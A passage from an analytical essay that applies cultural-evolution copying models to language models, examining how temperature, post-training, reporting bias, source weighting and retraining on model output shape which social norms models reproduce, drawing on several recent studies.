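Human learners with a content bias adopt A because they like it themselves. With a language model, the preference belongs to raters or developers. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the model to a student who produces several solutions and has human teachers pick the best. If those teachers reward whatever they think most people would approve of, the reward also depends on frequency, so s and p are no longer independent.

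Since sampling comes after reward training, temperature acts on both terms:

log-odds of A in the output = (log-odds of A in the training text + s) / T

With T = 0.8 and s = 0.5, a view gains if more than about 8% of the text favours it and loses otherwise. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) similarly compare the sampling formula with a general model of cultural evolution, in which one term depends on a variant's popularity and another on its usefulness. They caution that the sampling formula has no popularity term. That is true, but pretraining has already built frequency into the probabilities from which the program samples. This is a variant's frequency in a particular context rather than in the whole corpus.

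Several experiments found that raising the temperature did little to make models' answers more varied, which suggests that temperature isn't the main cause of their uniformity. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in two models fine-tuned on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In one model, about 7% of the predictions changed, and the measured spread of its answers rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions according to the norms of different cultures, and higher temperatures mainly changed the format and length of their replies.

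These results are compatible with a = 1/T if training had already concentrated the probability on one answer. A rival answer with a probability of 0.1% at T = 1 would rise to only 3% at T = 2. Much of the uniformity of finished chatbots may therefore come from post-training rather than low temperatures.

Models can also conform to a majority described in the prompt, and a = 1/T does not measure this tendency. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that this tendency hardly differed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in two models. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, found that higher temperatures weakened both conformity and the models' own preferences, at rates that varied by model.

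### One norm has many wordings

The rule a = 1/T is exact for a single choice between tokens. But a norm usually takes at least a sentence to state, and writers word it in many ways. Suppose a model splits 60% equally among six sentences in favour of tipping and gives 40% to one stock phrase against it. If every answer starts with "yes" or "no", sampling at T = 0.5 squares 0.6 and 0.4, and support for tipping rises to 69%. If the seven sentences all start with different words, sampling squares 0.1 six times and 0.4 once, and support falls to 27%. Greedy decoding in this second case would produce the stock phrase every time.

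*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Lowering the temperature favours openings with many unlikely continuations, while sharpening the distribution favours openings with a few likely ones.

A low temperature favours common wordings, which may not express the majority view. A minority view that is usually put in the same words may be sampled more often than a majority view that is put in many different ways. This weakens the prediction that sampling always suppresses rare norms, and it means that researchers can't infer a norm's exponent from the temperature setting alone. They can restore the exact match between temperature and exponent by asking for a one-token answer, such as a choice between A and B, but that may tell them little about what the model writes in an essay. For longer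 texts, they have to estimate the exponent from the output, just as researchers who study people have to estimate it from what people do.

### Norms that appear only in context

A model learns to predict what comes next from the text so far, so it can learn different norms for different settings. Suppose that a tenth of a corpus comes from a region where 90% of writers favour taking off one's shoes indoors, and that 5% of writers elsewhere do. The overall share is then 13.5%. If a model has learned these frequencies and samples at a temperature of 0.5, it recommends the practice in only 2.4% of its answers when the question gives no hint of the region. When the question names the region, it recommends the practice in 98.8% of its answers, which is more than the 90% of writers there who favour it.

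*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found a comparable pattern. It compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that did not. Models' answers differed considerably between the two, but the gap shrank sharply when a culturally relevant word preceded the local-language question. Naming the culture also made the answers more uniform and stereotyped. The calculation above would explain this, but post-training could have the same effect.

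A model that scores poorly in a local language may still know the local culture. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 locales and separated their general skill in a language from their knowledge of the local culture. Models nearly always accessed that knowledge better in the local language, but weaker skill in the language could hide the advantage. These tests mostly concern cultural knowledge, and a model can know a custom without recommending it.

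An auditor therefore has to distinguish a norm that a model has lost from one that it does not show by default. The model has kept the norm if, given a relevant context, it shows the norm about as often as text about that context does. The context must not state the norm, because the model could just repeat it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* leaves open whether the missing variety was lost or only not shown by default. Higher temperatures did not restore it, but the study did not try prompts designed to elicit diverse answers.

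In the copying models, a variant that nobody uses is extinct. A language model can retain a norm even if it never appears in a million default answers, so predictions of extinction apply to its default output and not necessarily to what it has learned. Cultural evolution theory can accommodate this by treating each context as a separate group, like the two villages with opposite customs. People also follow different rules at work and at home. But someone has to supply the context, and users who have never heard of a minority norm will not know to ask for it, so they may see only the default answer.

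### What people do and what they write

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens, a mismatch researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which get much more news coverage than motorcycle crashes even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links the bias to people's habit of leaving out the obvious, and finds that writers mention an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias may explain why models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Writing about norms is prone to the same bias, since people complain about queue-jumpers but seldom report that everyone queued.

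Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, provide a formula for this gap. If each person who does A is observed r times as often as each person who does B, the apparent share of A is

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose 95% of people queue, and each queue-jumper prompts 50 times as many mentions as each person who queues. Queuing then accounts for only 28% of the mentions. If r is the ratio of the two mention rates, uneven reporting adds log r to the log-odds of queue-jumping, just as a content bias of strength s would add s. A researcher who compares a model with a survey of behaviour could therefore mistake heavy reporting for a preference.

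Whether learners count individuals or instances can decide which custom survives. In one of Morgan and colleagues' examples, 31% of a group do A, and learners see each of them do it 1.5 times as often as they see each other person do the alternative (r = 1.5). Learners conform with an exponent of 1.5. Those who count individuals adopt A 23% of the time, and it dies out. Those who count instances see A 40% of the time and adopt it 36% of the time, so it grows and eventually takes over, even though it was the minority choice in what they first saw. Pretraining counts instances, so a prolific author counts many times, as does a page that appears in the corpus in several copies.

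The theory cannot predict a model's output from how many people follow a norm unless someone also measures how often they write about it. It can still predict what happens to the share of text about the norm. A complaint about queue-jumping implies that people ought to queue, so text may convey what people approve of better than it conveys what they do.

Larger models may correct some of the distortion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 did much better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgements. This is only weak evidence that scale would correct a model's picture of norms, because far more text indicates that bananas are yellow than records how many people obey a rule.

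### Who chooses the sources

Before training, developers choose sources, filter them for quality, remove duplicates and decide how often to repeat what remains. Suppose forum posts make up 90% of a corpus and 20% of them favour A, while reference works make up 10% and 80% of them favour A. Overall, 26% of the corpus favours A. If developers include the reference works three times, this rises to 35%. The prestige-bias formula gives the same result when a quarter of all copying is from the reference works.

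Human prestige bias starts when learners notice whom others admire and choose to copy those people. In pretraining, developers make much of that choice in advance. The theory's account of how prestige arises and reinforces itself may describe what developers consider a good source, but not how the model learns. Its prediction about side effects still holds, because a source that developers favour for its accuracy also brings its moral views and manners into the corpus.

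Models can learn to weigh sources by reliability to some extent. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking made-up aliases to famous people. A random string marked each definition. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, while definitions with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. In tests, its answers reflected the new definitions with the reliable string more than those with the unreliable one.

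The effect was small and noticeable only in models with about 1 billion parameters or more. In one test, the model even learned more from definitions with a new string than from those with the reliable string, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment supports an analogy with copying people who have been right before, but it does not show that a model gives extra weight to people whom others admire.

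### One model, millions of authors and users

People learn from a small number of others, whereas a model learns from text by millions of authors. This makes drift during learning much less important. If one document in a million states a view, a random sample of 10 million documents has only about a 0.005% chance of missing it. A hundred people who each copy one person at random would almost certainly miss a view that rare. But if a model does miss or distort a view, the mistake reaches all its users, while the mistakes of a hundred separate learners can partly cancel out.

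The copying formulas also assume that each learner adopts one variant, whereas a model assigns a probability to each variant. The simplest fix is to count answers instead of models. Each answer expresses one variant, so A's share is the fraction of answers that express A. The model is then a central source in one-to-many transmission, and its effect depends on whether it narrows the range of views it passes on. Greedy decoding narrows the range to one view per prompt, because everyone who enters the same prompt gets the same answer.

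However, users write different prompts, and models adjust their answers accordingly. Brinkmann and colleagues note that models have learned, from human text alone, a tendency to repeat users' stated views. A model that tells each user what that user already thinks will not make users' views more uniform. The prediction that one-to-many transmission produces uniformity should therefore hold best for questions that reveal little about the user.

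Whether any of these answers become norms depends on what people do with them. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, argue that a statistical regularity in machine text has no normative authority of its own. It can contribute to a norm only if people and institutions take it up, which they can do even if nobody trains another model on the text. The theory of copying can describe how a rule spreads through text, but we need evidence about readers' expectations to know whether they treat the rule as binding.

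### What would count against the theory

The formula can fit almost any single result because both its exponent and its content bias can be adjusted. An experiment that varies only how common a view is therefore needs to include at least three shares of training text favouring the view to test the formula. Suppose a model produces a view 23% of the time when 20% of its training text favours it, and 62% of the time when half does. Those results imply an exponent of about 1.2 and a content bias of about 0.5, which predict that the model will produce the view 90% of the time when 80% of the text favours it. If it did so only 65% of the time, the formula would fail for that view.

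Researchers would have no reason to apply the theory if such changes in the training text had no consistent effect on output. The theory would also be of little use for finished chatbots if post-training fixed their answers regardless of the pretraining text, and researchers would then need to study the preferences of raters and developers instead. If researchers needed a new exponent every time they rephrased a question, the formulas would describe past results without predicting new ones.

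## What theory predicts when model outputs become training data

If developers train a new model on text that an earlier model produced at a low temperature, the conformist bias shifts the share of each view again. The copying formulas predict how fast a minority view would disappear and how much adding human text would slow the loss.

### Two views and no human text

Suppose that 20% of the texts on some question favour view A and the rest favour view B. A first model trains on these texts and writes new ones, a second model trains only on what the first wrote, and so on. If pretraining reproduces shares exactly and each answer is a single choice between A and B, sampling raises the odds of A to the power a = 1/T. For a share p in the training text and a share q in the output, this means

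log-odds(q) = a × log-odds(p)

Each generation trains on the previous generation's output, so after n generations the log-odds of A are a^n times their initial value.

At T = 0.7, a is about 1.43. A share of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, and multiplying by a each generation gives −1.98, −2.83, −4.04 and −5.77. A's share therefore falls to 12%, 5.6%, 1.7% and 0.3% over four generations. A loses a larger fraction of its remaining share each time, from about two fifths in the first generation to more than four fifths in the fourth.

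A view that starts just under 50% takes longer to disappear. Starting from 49%, A takes about ten generations to fall to 20%, and then disappears as quickly as before. Only an exact tie persists. At T = 1 every share stays the same, and at higher temperatures every share moves towards 50%.

### Adding human text

Now suppose that people write a fraction u of every corpus without a model, and that a share h of their texts always favours A. The next corpus then contains A with share

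p′ = uh + (1 − u)q

With u = 0.5 and h = 20%, human text alone keeps A's share of the corpus at or above 10%, so A cannot die out. That share falls from 20% to 16%, then to 14%, and settles near 13%. A's share of the model's output settles near 6%, less than a third of its support among human writers.

| Human share of the corpus | A in the corpus, long run | A in the output, long run |
|---|---|---|
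| 100% | 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 13% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Human text keeps A from dying out but doesn't stop it from being under-represented. Even if the corpus contained no model output, A would make up only 12% of the answers, because sampling takes place after training. Developers can undo the further drop from 12% to 6% by filtering out synthetic text, but they would have to change how the model samples to undo the initial drop to 12%.

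When the human share is very small, the corpus's earlier makeup also affects where it settles. Suppose that 80% of all texts once favoured A, but only 20% of new human texts do. If people write half the corpus (u = 0.5), A's share of the corpus falls to 13%. If they write a tenth of it (u = 0.1), A settles at about 85% of the corpus and 92% of the model's output. This is lock-in in a strict sense, because A keeps its majority in the corpus however long people hold their new view. With these figures, lock-in can happen only if people write less than about 12% of the corpus.

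Estimates of u vary by genre. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that, in late 2024, language models helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Those shares would still be far from the range where lock-in appears, but the figures are two years old and cover only press releases.

### When the model favours the minority view

If the model also has a content bias of strength s towards A, the loop without human text has the same tipping point as a group of conformist learners, at log-odds of −s/(a − 1). For s = 0.5 and a = 1.43, the tipping point is a share of about 24%. If A starts at 20%, it falls to 11% in four generations despite the bias in its favour. If it starts at 30%, it has a majority after four generations and 94% after seven.

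Stronger biases soon outweigh conformity. With s = 2, the tipping point is below 1%, so almost any view that developers reward this much would take over. The tipping point also depends on where the bias enters. In these figures, s is the bias in the published output. If reward training produced a bias of 0.5 before sampling, sampling would amplify that too, and the tipping point would be about 16%.

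### What the illustration assumes

These figures are not forecasts. They assume two views, one type of model, the same temperature and bias in every generation, a corpus so large that chance plays no part, and no selection of which outputs to publish. They also treat a norm as a single choice, although a real norm has many wordings, and they ignore context, so they describe only default answers.

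The calculation without human text also assumes that each new corpus completely replaces the old one. If model output replaced only a quarter of the corpus each time, A would be at 12% after four generations instead of 0.3%, but it would still decline toward zero.

The assumption that human writers keep their views matters more. Suppose u is 0.5 again, but the share of human texts favouring A moves a tenth of the way towards the model's output in each generation. That share then falls from 20% to about 10% in ten generations, and it keeps falling because nothing outside the loop renews the view. Any amount of copying from the model eventually has this result. Human text preserves a minority view only as long as something other than the model sustains it, such as personal experience, family or a church. Liapis and Panagopoulos make a related point when they describe the social loop between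 people and model output as upstream of retraining, since it determines what future corpora contain.

### Drift in a loop without bias

Riis studied the effect of chance when the loop has no bias. The models are n-grams, which predict the next word from the preceding n − 1 words by counting what followed them in the corpus. In each generation, a program fits a model to the corpus and replaces some of the corpus with text sampled from the model at T = 1. For single words and full replacement, Riis proves that this process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard account of genetic drift, which is the unbiased copying described earlier with words in place of people.

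If a word has frequency p and the new text contains M words, the probability that the word is missing from it is

(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation's 100,000. These models give zero probability to any word missing from their training text, so the loss is permanent. Replacing only a quarter of the text in each generation reduces the chance of losing the word in one generation to 19%, but doesn't change the chance that it eventually dies out. For a word that accounts for k of the M words in the text, that chance is 1 − k/M whatever fraction is replaced.

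Riis trained successive models on their predecessors' output, starting with the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The models predicted each word from the previous two. After twelve generations of full replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. Fewer sequences remained because a sequence survives only if all its words survive and appear in the right order. When a sequence is lost, the model falls back on a shorter context that many other phrases share, and the prose becomes more generic. Drift can also improve a text, because it removes rare mistakes along with everything else that is rare. In a test with Austen's text, it removed spelling variants that Riis had inserted.

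These corpora are tiny compared with those used to train language models. Drift weakens as a corpus grows, but conformist and content biases act on proportions, so they are equally strong at any size. In a corpus with ten million texts on a question, chance typically moves a 20% share by about 0.01 percentage points in one generation, while sampling at T = 0.7 moves it by 8 points, about 600 times as much. For a view held in one text in a thousand, chance changes the share by about 1% of its value, while sampling at T = 0.7 cuts it to a twentieth of its value. Even a mild exponent of 1.1 would halve it.

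Drift therefore seriously threatens only views with a handful of supporters in the corpus. A view needs a share of about 3/M to have a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of M texts. But M counts only texts about the question, and there may be few of these for a local custom or in a small language. If two of a thousand texts about a custom defend a minority version, there is a 14% chance that none of the next thousand will.

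Conformity can also make a view so rare that it disappears by chance. In the example without human text, A would fall to about one text in 20 million after seven generations, and would more likely than not be missing from a corpus of ten million texts.

### Publication that mirrors and publication that selects

People publish only some of what a model writes, and Riis distinguishes two kinds of rule for what gets published. Under a descriptive rule, publishers put out what the model generates, or recycle what is already in the corpus, without applying any standard. Under a normative rule, they first score or check text for criteria such as correctness, quality or novelty.

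Riis proves that if descriptive publication leaves a corpus unchanged, that corpus has no structure beyond the model's window of n words. For example, suppose a model trained on the sequence 001001001 predicts each digit from only the one before it. In the sequence, 0 is followed equally often by 0 and by 1, so the model will sometimes produce 000, which never occurred. If its output becomes the next corpus, the original pattern is lost. A norm might lose a condition stated earlier in the text in the same way. A rule that guests take off their shoes only if the host has done so might lose the part about the host. Current language models use much longer contexts than any n-gram model, so such conditions would not be the first thing they lost. Riis uses n-gram models because they can be solved exactly, and does not claim that language models behave like them in detail.

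Under a normative rule, longer structure can persist if the standard requires it. Riis proves this for soft rules, which make poor text less likely without banning it. A simulation compared descriptive and normative publication using an alphabet of five symbols, blocks of five symbols and models limited to three symbols at a time. Longer structure was measured by the number of extra bits needed to encode a block using only the three-symbol patterns. This number fell almost to zero within 40 generations under descriptive publication, but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under normative publication.

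In the simulation's normative case, 80% of each new corpus came from a fixed target distribution drawn at random beforehand. This has the same effect as a human share of 80% in the two-view example, since the same material returns to the corpus every time. The simulation therefore shows only that a constant outside standard preserves structure. Editors whose standards change with what they read might preserve much less.

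Selection can also preserve structure without preserving minority views. Riis notes that in open-ended prose, selection may reinforce patterns that social or editorial preferences already favour. Selection for quality is a content bias, so it helps a minority view only if the people judging quality like that view. Selection for novelty favours whatever is rare. For example, if publishers weighted each view by its share in the training text raised to the power −0.43, they would cancel the effect of sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

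Whichever rule publishers use, later models inherit its effects, because pretraining reproduces the frequencies in the selected text.

Riis also solved the extreme case of greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most frequent pattern. Different patterns can then coexist in a stable corpus only if they have no context in common, because in a shared context the less frequent one disappears. For example, a regional custom could survive if writers always named the region first, but a minority answer to a question that everyone asks in the same words would disappear.

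### Assistants that remember what their users used to value

A single model that serves everyone is not the only possibility, since assistants can also adapt to each user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Values are positions in a space with many dimensions. The assistant's picture of its user, M, is a running average of the user's past values V:

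M′ = (1 − λ)M + λV

The user's values change in turn:

V′ = V + k(M − V) + w(E − V) + influence of neighbours + random exploration

E stands for the values that currently work best in the user's society, w for how fast the user learns them from experience, and k (which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength") for how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards M. Since M is an average over the past, the assistant pulls the user towards earlier values whenever the user's values are changing.

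If E moves at a constant speed v, the user ends up trailing it by a distance of

v(k + λ)/(λw)

With the simulations' default settings (k = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), users lag 40 time steps behind their society. They would lag 20 steps without an assistant and 120 with k = 0.5. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the default lag would fall from 40 steps to 24. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the lag added by the assistant always increases with k, so any constant pull above zero adds some. They suggest weakening the pull while the user is adjusting to a change.

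Users in this model would have trouble noticing the problem, because they rely on the assistant as long as its values resemble their own, and the distance between their values and the assistant's is v/λ for any k. A stronger pull therefore leaves users further behind without making them use the assistant less.

After a sudden change in E, users whose assistants pull strongly on them recover slowly, which the paper describes as value lock-in. But the paper also proves that the equations are always stable, so if E then stays fixed, every user eventually reaches E. By contrast, the corpus with 10% human text in the earlier example never recovers, because of the conformist exponent. All the forces in the assistant model are proportional to distance, and such forces cannot produce two stable outcomes.

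The delay can spread from users to society. If norms move towards what people currently value, also at rate w, they change at half the speed of the outside pressures even without assistants, and at a third of the speed of those pressures with the default assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

Two extensions of the model add influences that users share. In the first, developers also pull every assistant towards a fixed set of values. Suppose two groups who never meet live in societies that favour +1 and −1, and developers favour 0. If each assistant weights the developers' values and its user's equally, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings. In the second extension, assistants learn from one another's output. If two assistants learn from each other as fast as from their users, the users end up at about +0.43 and −0.43 under the same settings.

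In the model, every move towards E is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this would be wrong if, for example, a society were abandoning protections for human rights. In that case, an assistant that held its users to their earlier values would do some good.

### Fixed, retrained and personalised writing assistants

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writing style. It covers the form of language, not its content, so applying its results to norms is an extrapolation. In the model, each writer has a current style, described by how often they use each of a set of linguistic features, and a preferred style that never changes. Each time a writer uses an assistant, their current style moves part of the way towards a weighted average of the assistant's style (weight c) and their preferred style (weight 1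 − c), where c measures conformity.

If everyone uses the same fixed assistant, each author's style ends up at that mixture. When authors have the same c, the differences between their styles shrink to 1 − c times the differences between their preferences, so half of each difference remains if c = 0.5.

Retraining the shared assistant on what the authors write does not change the size of these differences. It changes only the style that authors converge on, which becomes an average of their own preferences weighted by 1 − c, so an author who conforms less has more influence. For example, if 90% of authors conform with c = 0.8 and 10% with c = 0.2, the 10% determine 31% of the assistant's style.

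The two-view example predicts the opposite for a minority, because its model exaggerates the majority in each generation. Thejaswi and colleagues' assistant averages its inputs, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, and a minority that resists it can gain ground. Whether retraining hurts a committed minority therefore depends on both how the assistant samples and the minority's size.

Personalised assistants learn partly from their own user, with weight ρ, and partly from everyone. Differences between authors then shrink to

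(1 − c)/(1 − ρc)

times the differences between their preferences. With c = 0.5 and ρ = 2/3, three quarters of each difference remains instead of half. With ρ = 1, all of it remains, because the assistant simply mirrors its user.

In simulations with 100 authors, average diversity started at about 0.175. After 200 steps, it was 0.057 without personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation. Diversity was also lower with the retrained shared assistant than with the fixed one. This does not contradict the result above, because the simulated authors differed in how much they conformed. The numbers illustrate the equations, which nobody has fitted to real writers.

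The paper also examines why authors would conform to the assistant's style. It assumes that they gain from clear and polished writing, dislike departing from their own style, and benefit from being distinguishable from others. An author who moves towards the assistant's style makes everyone else a little less distinctive, but has no reason to take that into account. If authors deviate from the assistant's style in unrelated ways, each one who conforms does so more than would be best for the group. For some values of the costs and benefits, everyone conforms to some degree even though the group would be better off if nobody did. The argument fails for authors with very similar styles, because one of them can make the other more distinctive by conforming.

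### Whether personalisation preserves diversity

Thejaswi and colleagues conclude that personalised assistants can preserve diversity, but in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, groups can lose their differences even when everyone has a personal assistant. The conclusions differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about whether people influence one another directly.

Writers in the writing model affect each other only through the assistant. If each assistant learns only from its own user, that influence disappears and everyone keeps their preferred style. Users in the other model also learn from their neighbours. When a society has two groups, one favouring +1 and the other −1, the default strength of social influence moves them to +0.33 and −0.33. Personal assistants don't change this result, because once the society has stopped changing, each assistant matches its user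 and no longer influences them.

The models also differ in what counteracts change in people. An author's preferred style is fixed, and the author would return to it after giving up the assistant. A personal assistant's picture of its user changes with the user, after a delay. It can slow the loss of existing differences between groups, but for the same reason, if two societies begin to develop in different directions, users with such assistants will take longer to diverge.

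In both models, a purely personal assistant in a stable society leaves people where they would have been without any assistant. It preserves more diversity than a shared assistant that pulls everyone towards one style, but it doesn't protect people from the influence of others. For social norms, the more realistic assumption is that people influence each other directly, because people follow norms partly based on what they expect of others.

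## Training experiments that vary how common a view is and who states it

Whether a minority view survives repeated retraining depends largely on the exponent a for a single round of training and sampling. Researchers can estimate a by writing training data in which they set the share of examples that express a view. They can also keep that share fixed and change who states the view or the reasons given for it.

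### Mixing two groups' opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, keeping those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They kept 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with a high-school education or less, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They set aside half of the questions for testing, reworded each of the others in 25 ways, and paired each rewording with one group's most common answer. They varied the share of answers that came from the first group in each pair from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points, while keeping the questions the same.

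The experiments used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Training always began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the given answer, much as in pretraining. Some models then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both. DPO shows a model both groups' answers and raises the probability of the one marked as preferred relative to the other. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question eight times and is rewarded for answers that match one group's view. That view is chosen at random, and is the first group's with probability p. Only the last stage of training used an uneven mixture.

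Liu and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Of the model's answers that match either group, their agreement score is the share that match the first group. If models copied in proportion, training on 60% Democratic answers would give a score of 60%.

When the models answered directly, the majority view nearly always had a larger share of their answers than of the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, 72% of Llama's answers were Democratic when 60% of the training answers were, and 26% were when 40% of the training answers were. When 80% of the training answers came from college graduates, 97% of Llama's answers matched the graduates' answers. Krestnikov had earlier found a similar pattern in mathematics with small models.

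The table shows the majority's average gain across mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding the even split. The largest possible average is 25 points.

| Training | Average gain of the majority, in points | Lowest and highest gain across models and groups | Exponent that would give the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | 2.9 |
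| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | 2.2 |

The gain persisted when the researchers added up to five times as many general-knowledge questions to the training data. This supports the theory's definition of p as a share of the texts about a question, not of the whole corpus.

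### Reading the curve as an exponent

An exponent of 2.6 would mean strong conformity, equivalent to sampling at a temperature of about 0.4. But the agreement score exaggerates the exponent because it counts only each question's most probable answer. Suppose a model copies frequencies exactly, and answers are assigned at random to the 25 versions of each question. If 60% of all answers are Democratic, Democratic answers will outnumber Republican ones on about 85% of the questions. The model would then score about 85%, even though its probabilities had no conformist bias.

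Liu and colleagues recognized part of this problem and repeated the analysis with a score that uses all the probabilities. The majority still gained, though by less, and the gain shrank most for supervised fine-tuning. However, this score compares the model with the groups' actual survey answers, which are often much closer together than the training answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose A. If 60% of the training answers are A and the model copies that share exactly, it is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans, and the formula gives it a Democratic score of 100%.

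The models' confidence is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability. An even split between two answers scores 0 on a two-option question and 0.57 on a five-option question. After supervised fine-tuning on the even mixture, average confidence was below 0.25, which is compatible with unbiased copying. After DPO it was about 0.7, which is too high for an even split. So DPO concentrates the probabilities, whereas the apparent conformity after supervised fine-tuning may come largely from counting only the top answer. At a temperature near zero, users would see the exaggerated majority after either kind of training.

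The exponent form also fits rare views less well. For the religious groups, fine-tuned Llama scored 71% when evangelicals supplied 60% of the answers, which implies an exponent of 2.2. That exponent predicts that a 10% share should fall below 1%, or fewer than one of the 52 questions. Llama scored 6%, or about three questions. Boyd and Richerson's formula can produce the fall from 10% to 6%, but even with full conformity it raises a 60% majority only to 65%, short of the observed 71%. Three questions are too few to choose a better formula, but the mismatch is a reason not to extrapolate from evenly matched views to rare ones.

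### Answers after reasoning

In a second version of the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning leading to each assigned answer, and the trained models wrote their own reasoning before choosing an option. Their agreement scores rose almost in proportion to the training shares, so the exponent across questions was close to 1. On the two training paths that ended with DPO, the majority view ended slightly below its training share.

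Varied wording could explain this. Reasoning can begin in many ways, so always choosing the most probable next word won't necessarily lead to the more common conclusion, as in the earlier example of seven sentences about tipping. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The scores were proportional only as an average over many questions. The models always chose the most probable next word and were almost certain of their answer once they had finished reasoning, so someone who asked the same question repeatedly would get the same answer. The minority view survived as the answer to some questions and disappeared from others. A proportional average therefore does little to protect a minority norm about a single situation, such as tipping in restaurants.

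### How earlier training affects later training

The copying formulas assume that only a view's current share matters. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model on one mixture of opinions and then on another. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, the model reached an even split when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its original preference. But after DPO on an even mixture, the model stayed close to its original preference.

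The mathematics of the two methods explains the difference. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, and the minimum does not depend on where training starts. For DPO, let u be the change in the log-odds of A against B, and let p be the share of examples that mark A as preferred. The average loss is

−p log σ(βu) − (1 − p) log σ(−βu)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β controls how far the model moves. The loss is smallest when σ(βu) = p, which gives

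log-odds after = log-odds before + log-odds(p)/β

An even mixture has log-odds of zero, so it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, so the ideal result for a model that starts evenly split is an exponent of 10, which turns 60% of the examples into 98% of the probability. A model that starts at 99% A needs 61% opposing examples to reach an even split. In the experiment, models with strong preferences also needed a clear majority of opposing examples.

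Paths ending in GRPO produced the weakest amplification, contrary to what the theory of reward training would suggest. Liu and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and without one, maximising the average reward should eventually leave only the majority answer. They think amplification was probably weak because GRPO learns from differences between the eight sampled answers. When a model is already confident, it gives the same answer eight times, so GRPO has little to learn from.

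A small gain for the majority can therefore mean that a model hardly responded to the new data, not that it copied the data faithfully. After DPO followed by GRPO, Llama still gave the evangelical answer to 15% of the religion questions, even though none of the answers in the final training stage were evangelical. With the same methods in the same order on the party questions, 4 of 11 Llama models, 5 of 11 Qwen models and 8 of 11 OLMo models could not return to an even split under any final mixture. The old view persisted in the models' weights even when the new examples opposed it, whereas in the earlier example of lock-in it persisted because the corpus was full of it.

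### Learning a view or learning an answer

If a model has learned a group's outlook rather than only memorised its answers, it should apply that outlook to questions that were not in the training data. On questions that Liu and colleagues held out of training, the models moved towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. Most of this shift occurred as a group's share of those answers rose from 30% to 70%, and further increases added little. In 43 of the 45 combinations of model, topic and training method, the average shift was less than proportional to the change in share.

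The spillover was weaker for education than for party or religion. Someone's party may predict their views on other matters better than their education does. If so, the models learned that certain opinions go together, a pattern that the formulas for two competing variants leave out. A minority norm might then gain or lose support in a model because of training text about quite different norms.

This spillover is harder to interpret because the models had partly learned to choose high or low numbers, a habit that would carry over to new questions without any political outlook. Many survey questions have ordered options, numbered from 1. When the researchers reversed the options but kept the numbers in ascending order, the effect of training usually reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers now gave fewer of them. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect,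 in some cases shrinking the gap between the lowest and highest scores by as much as 60 points.

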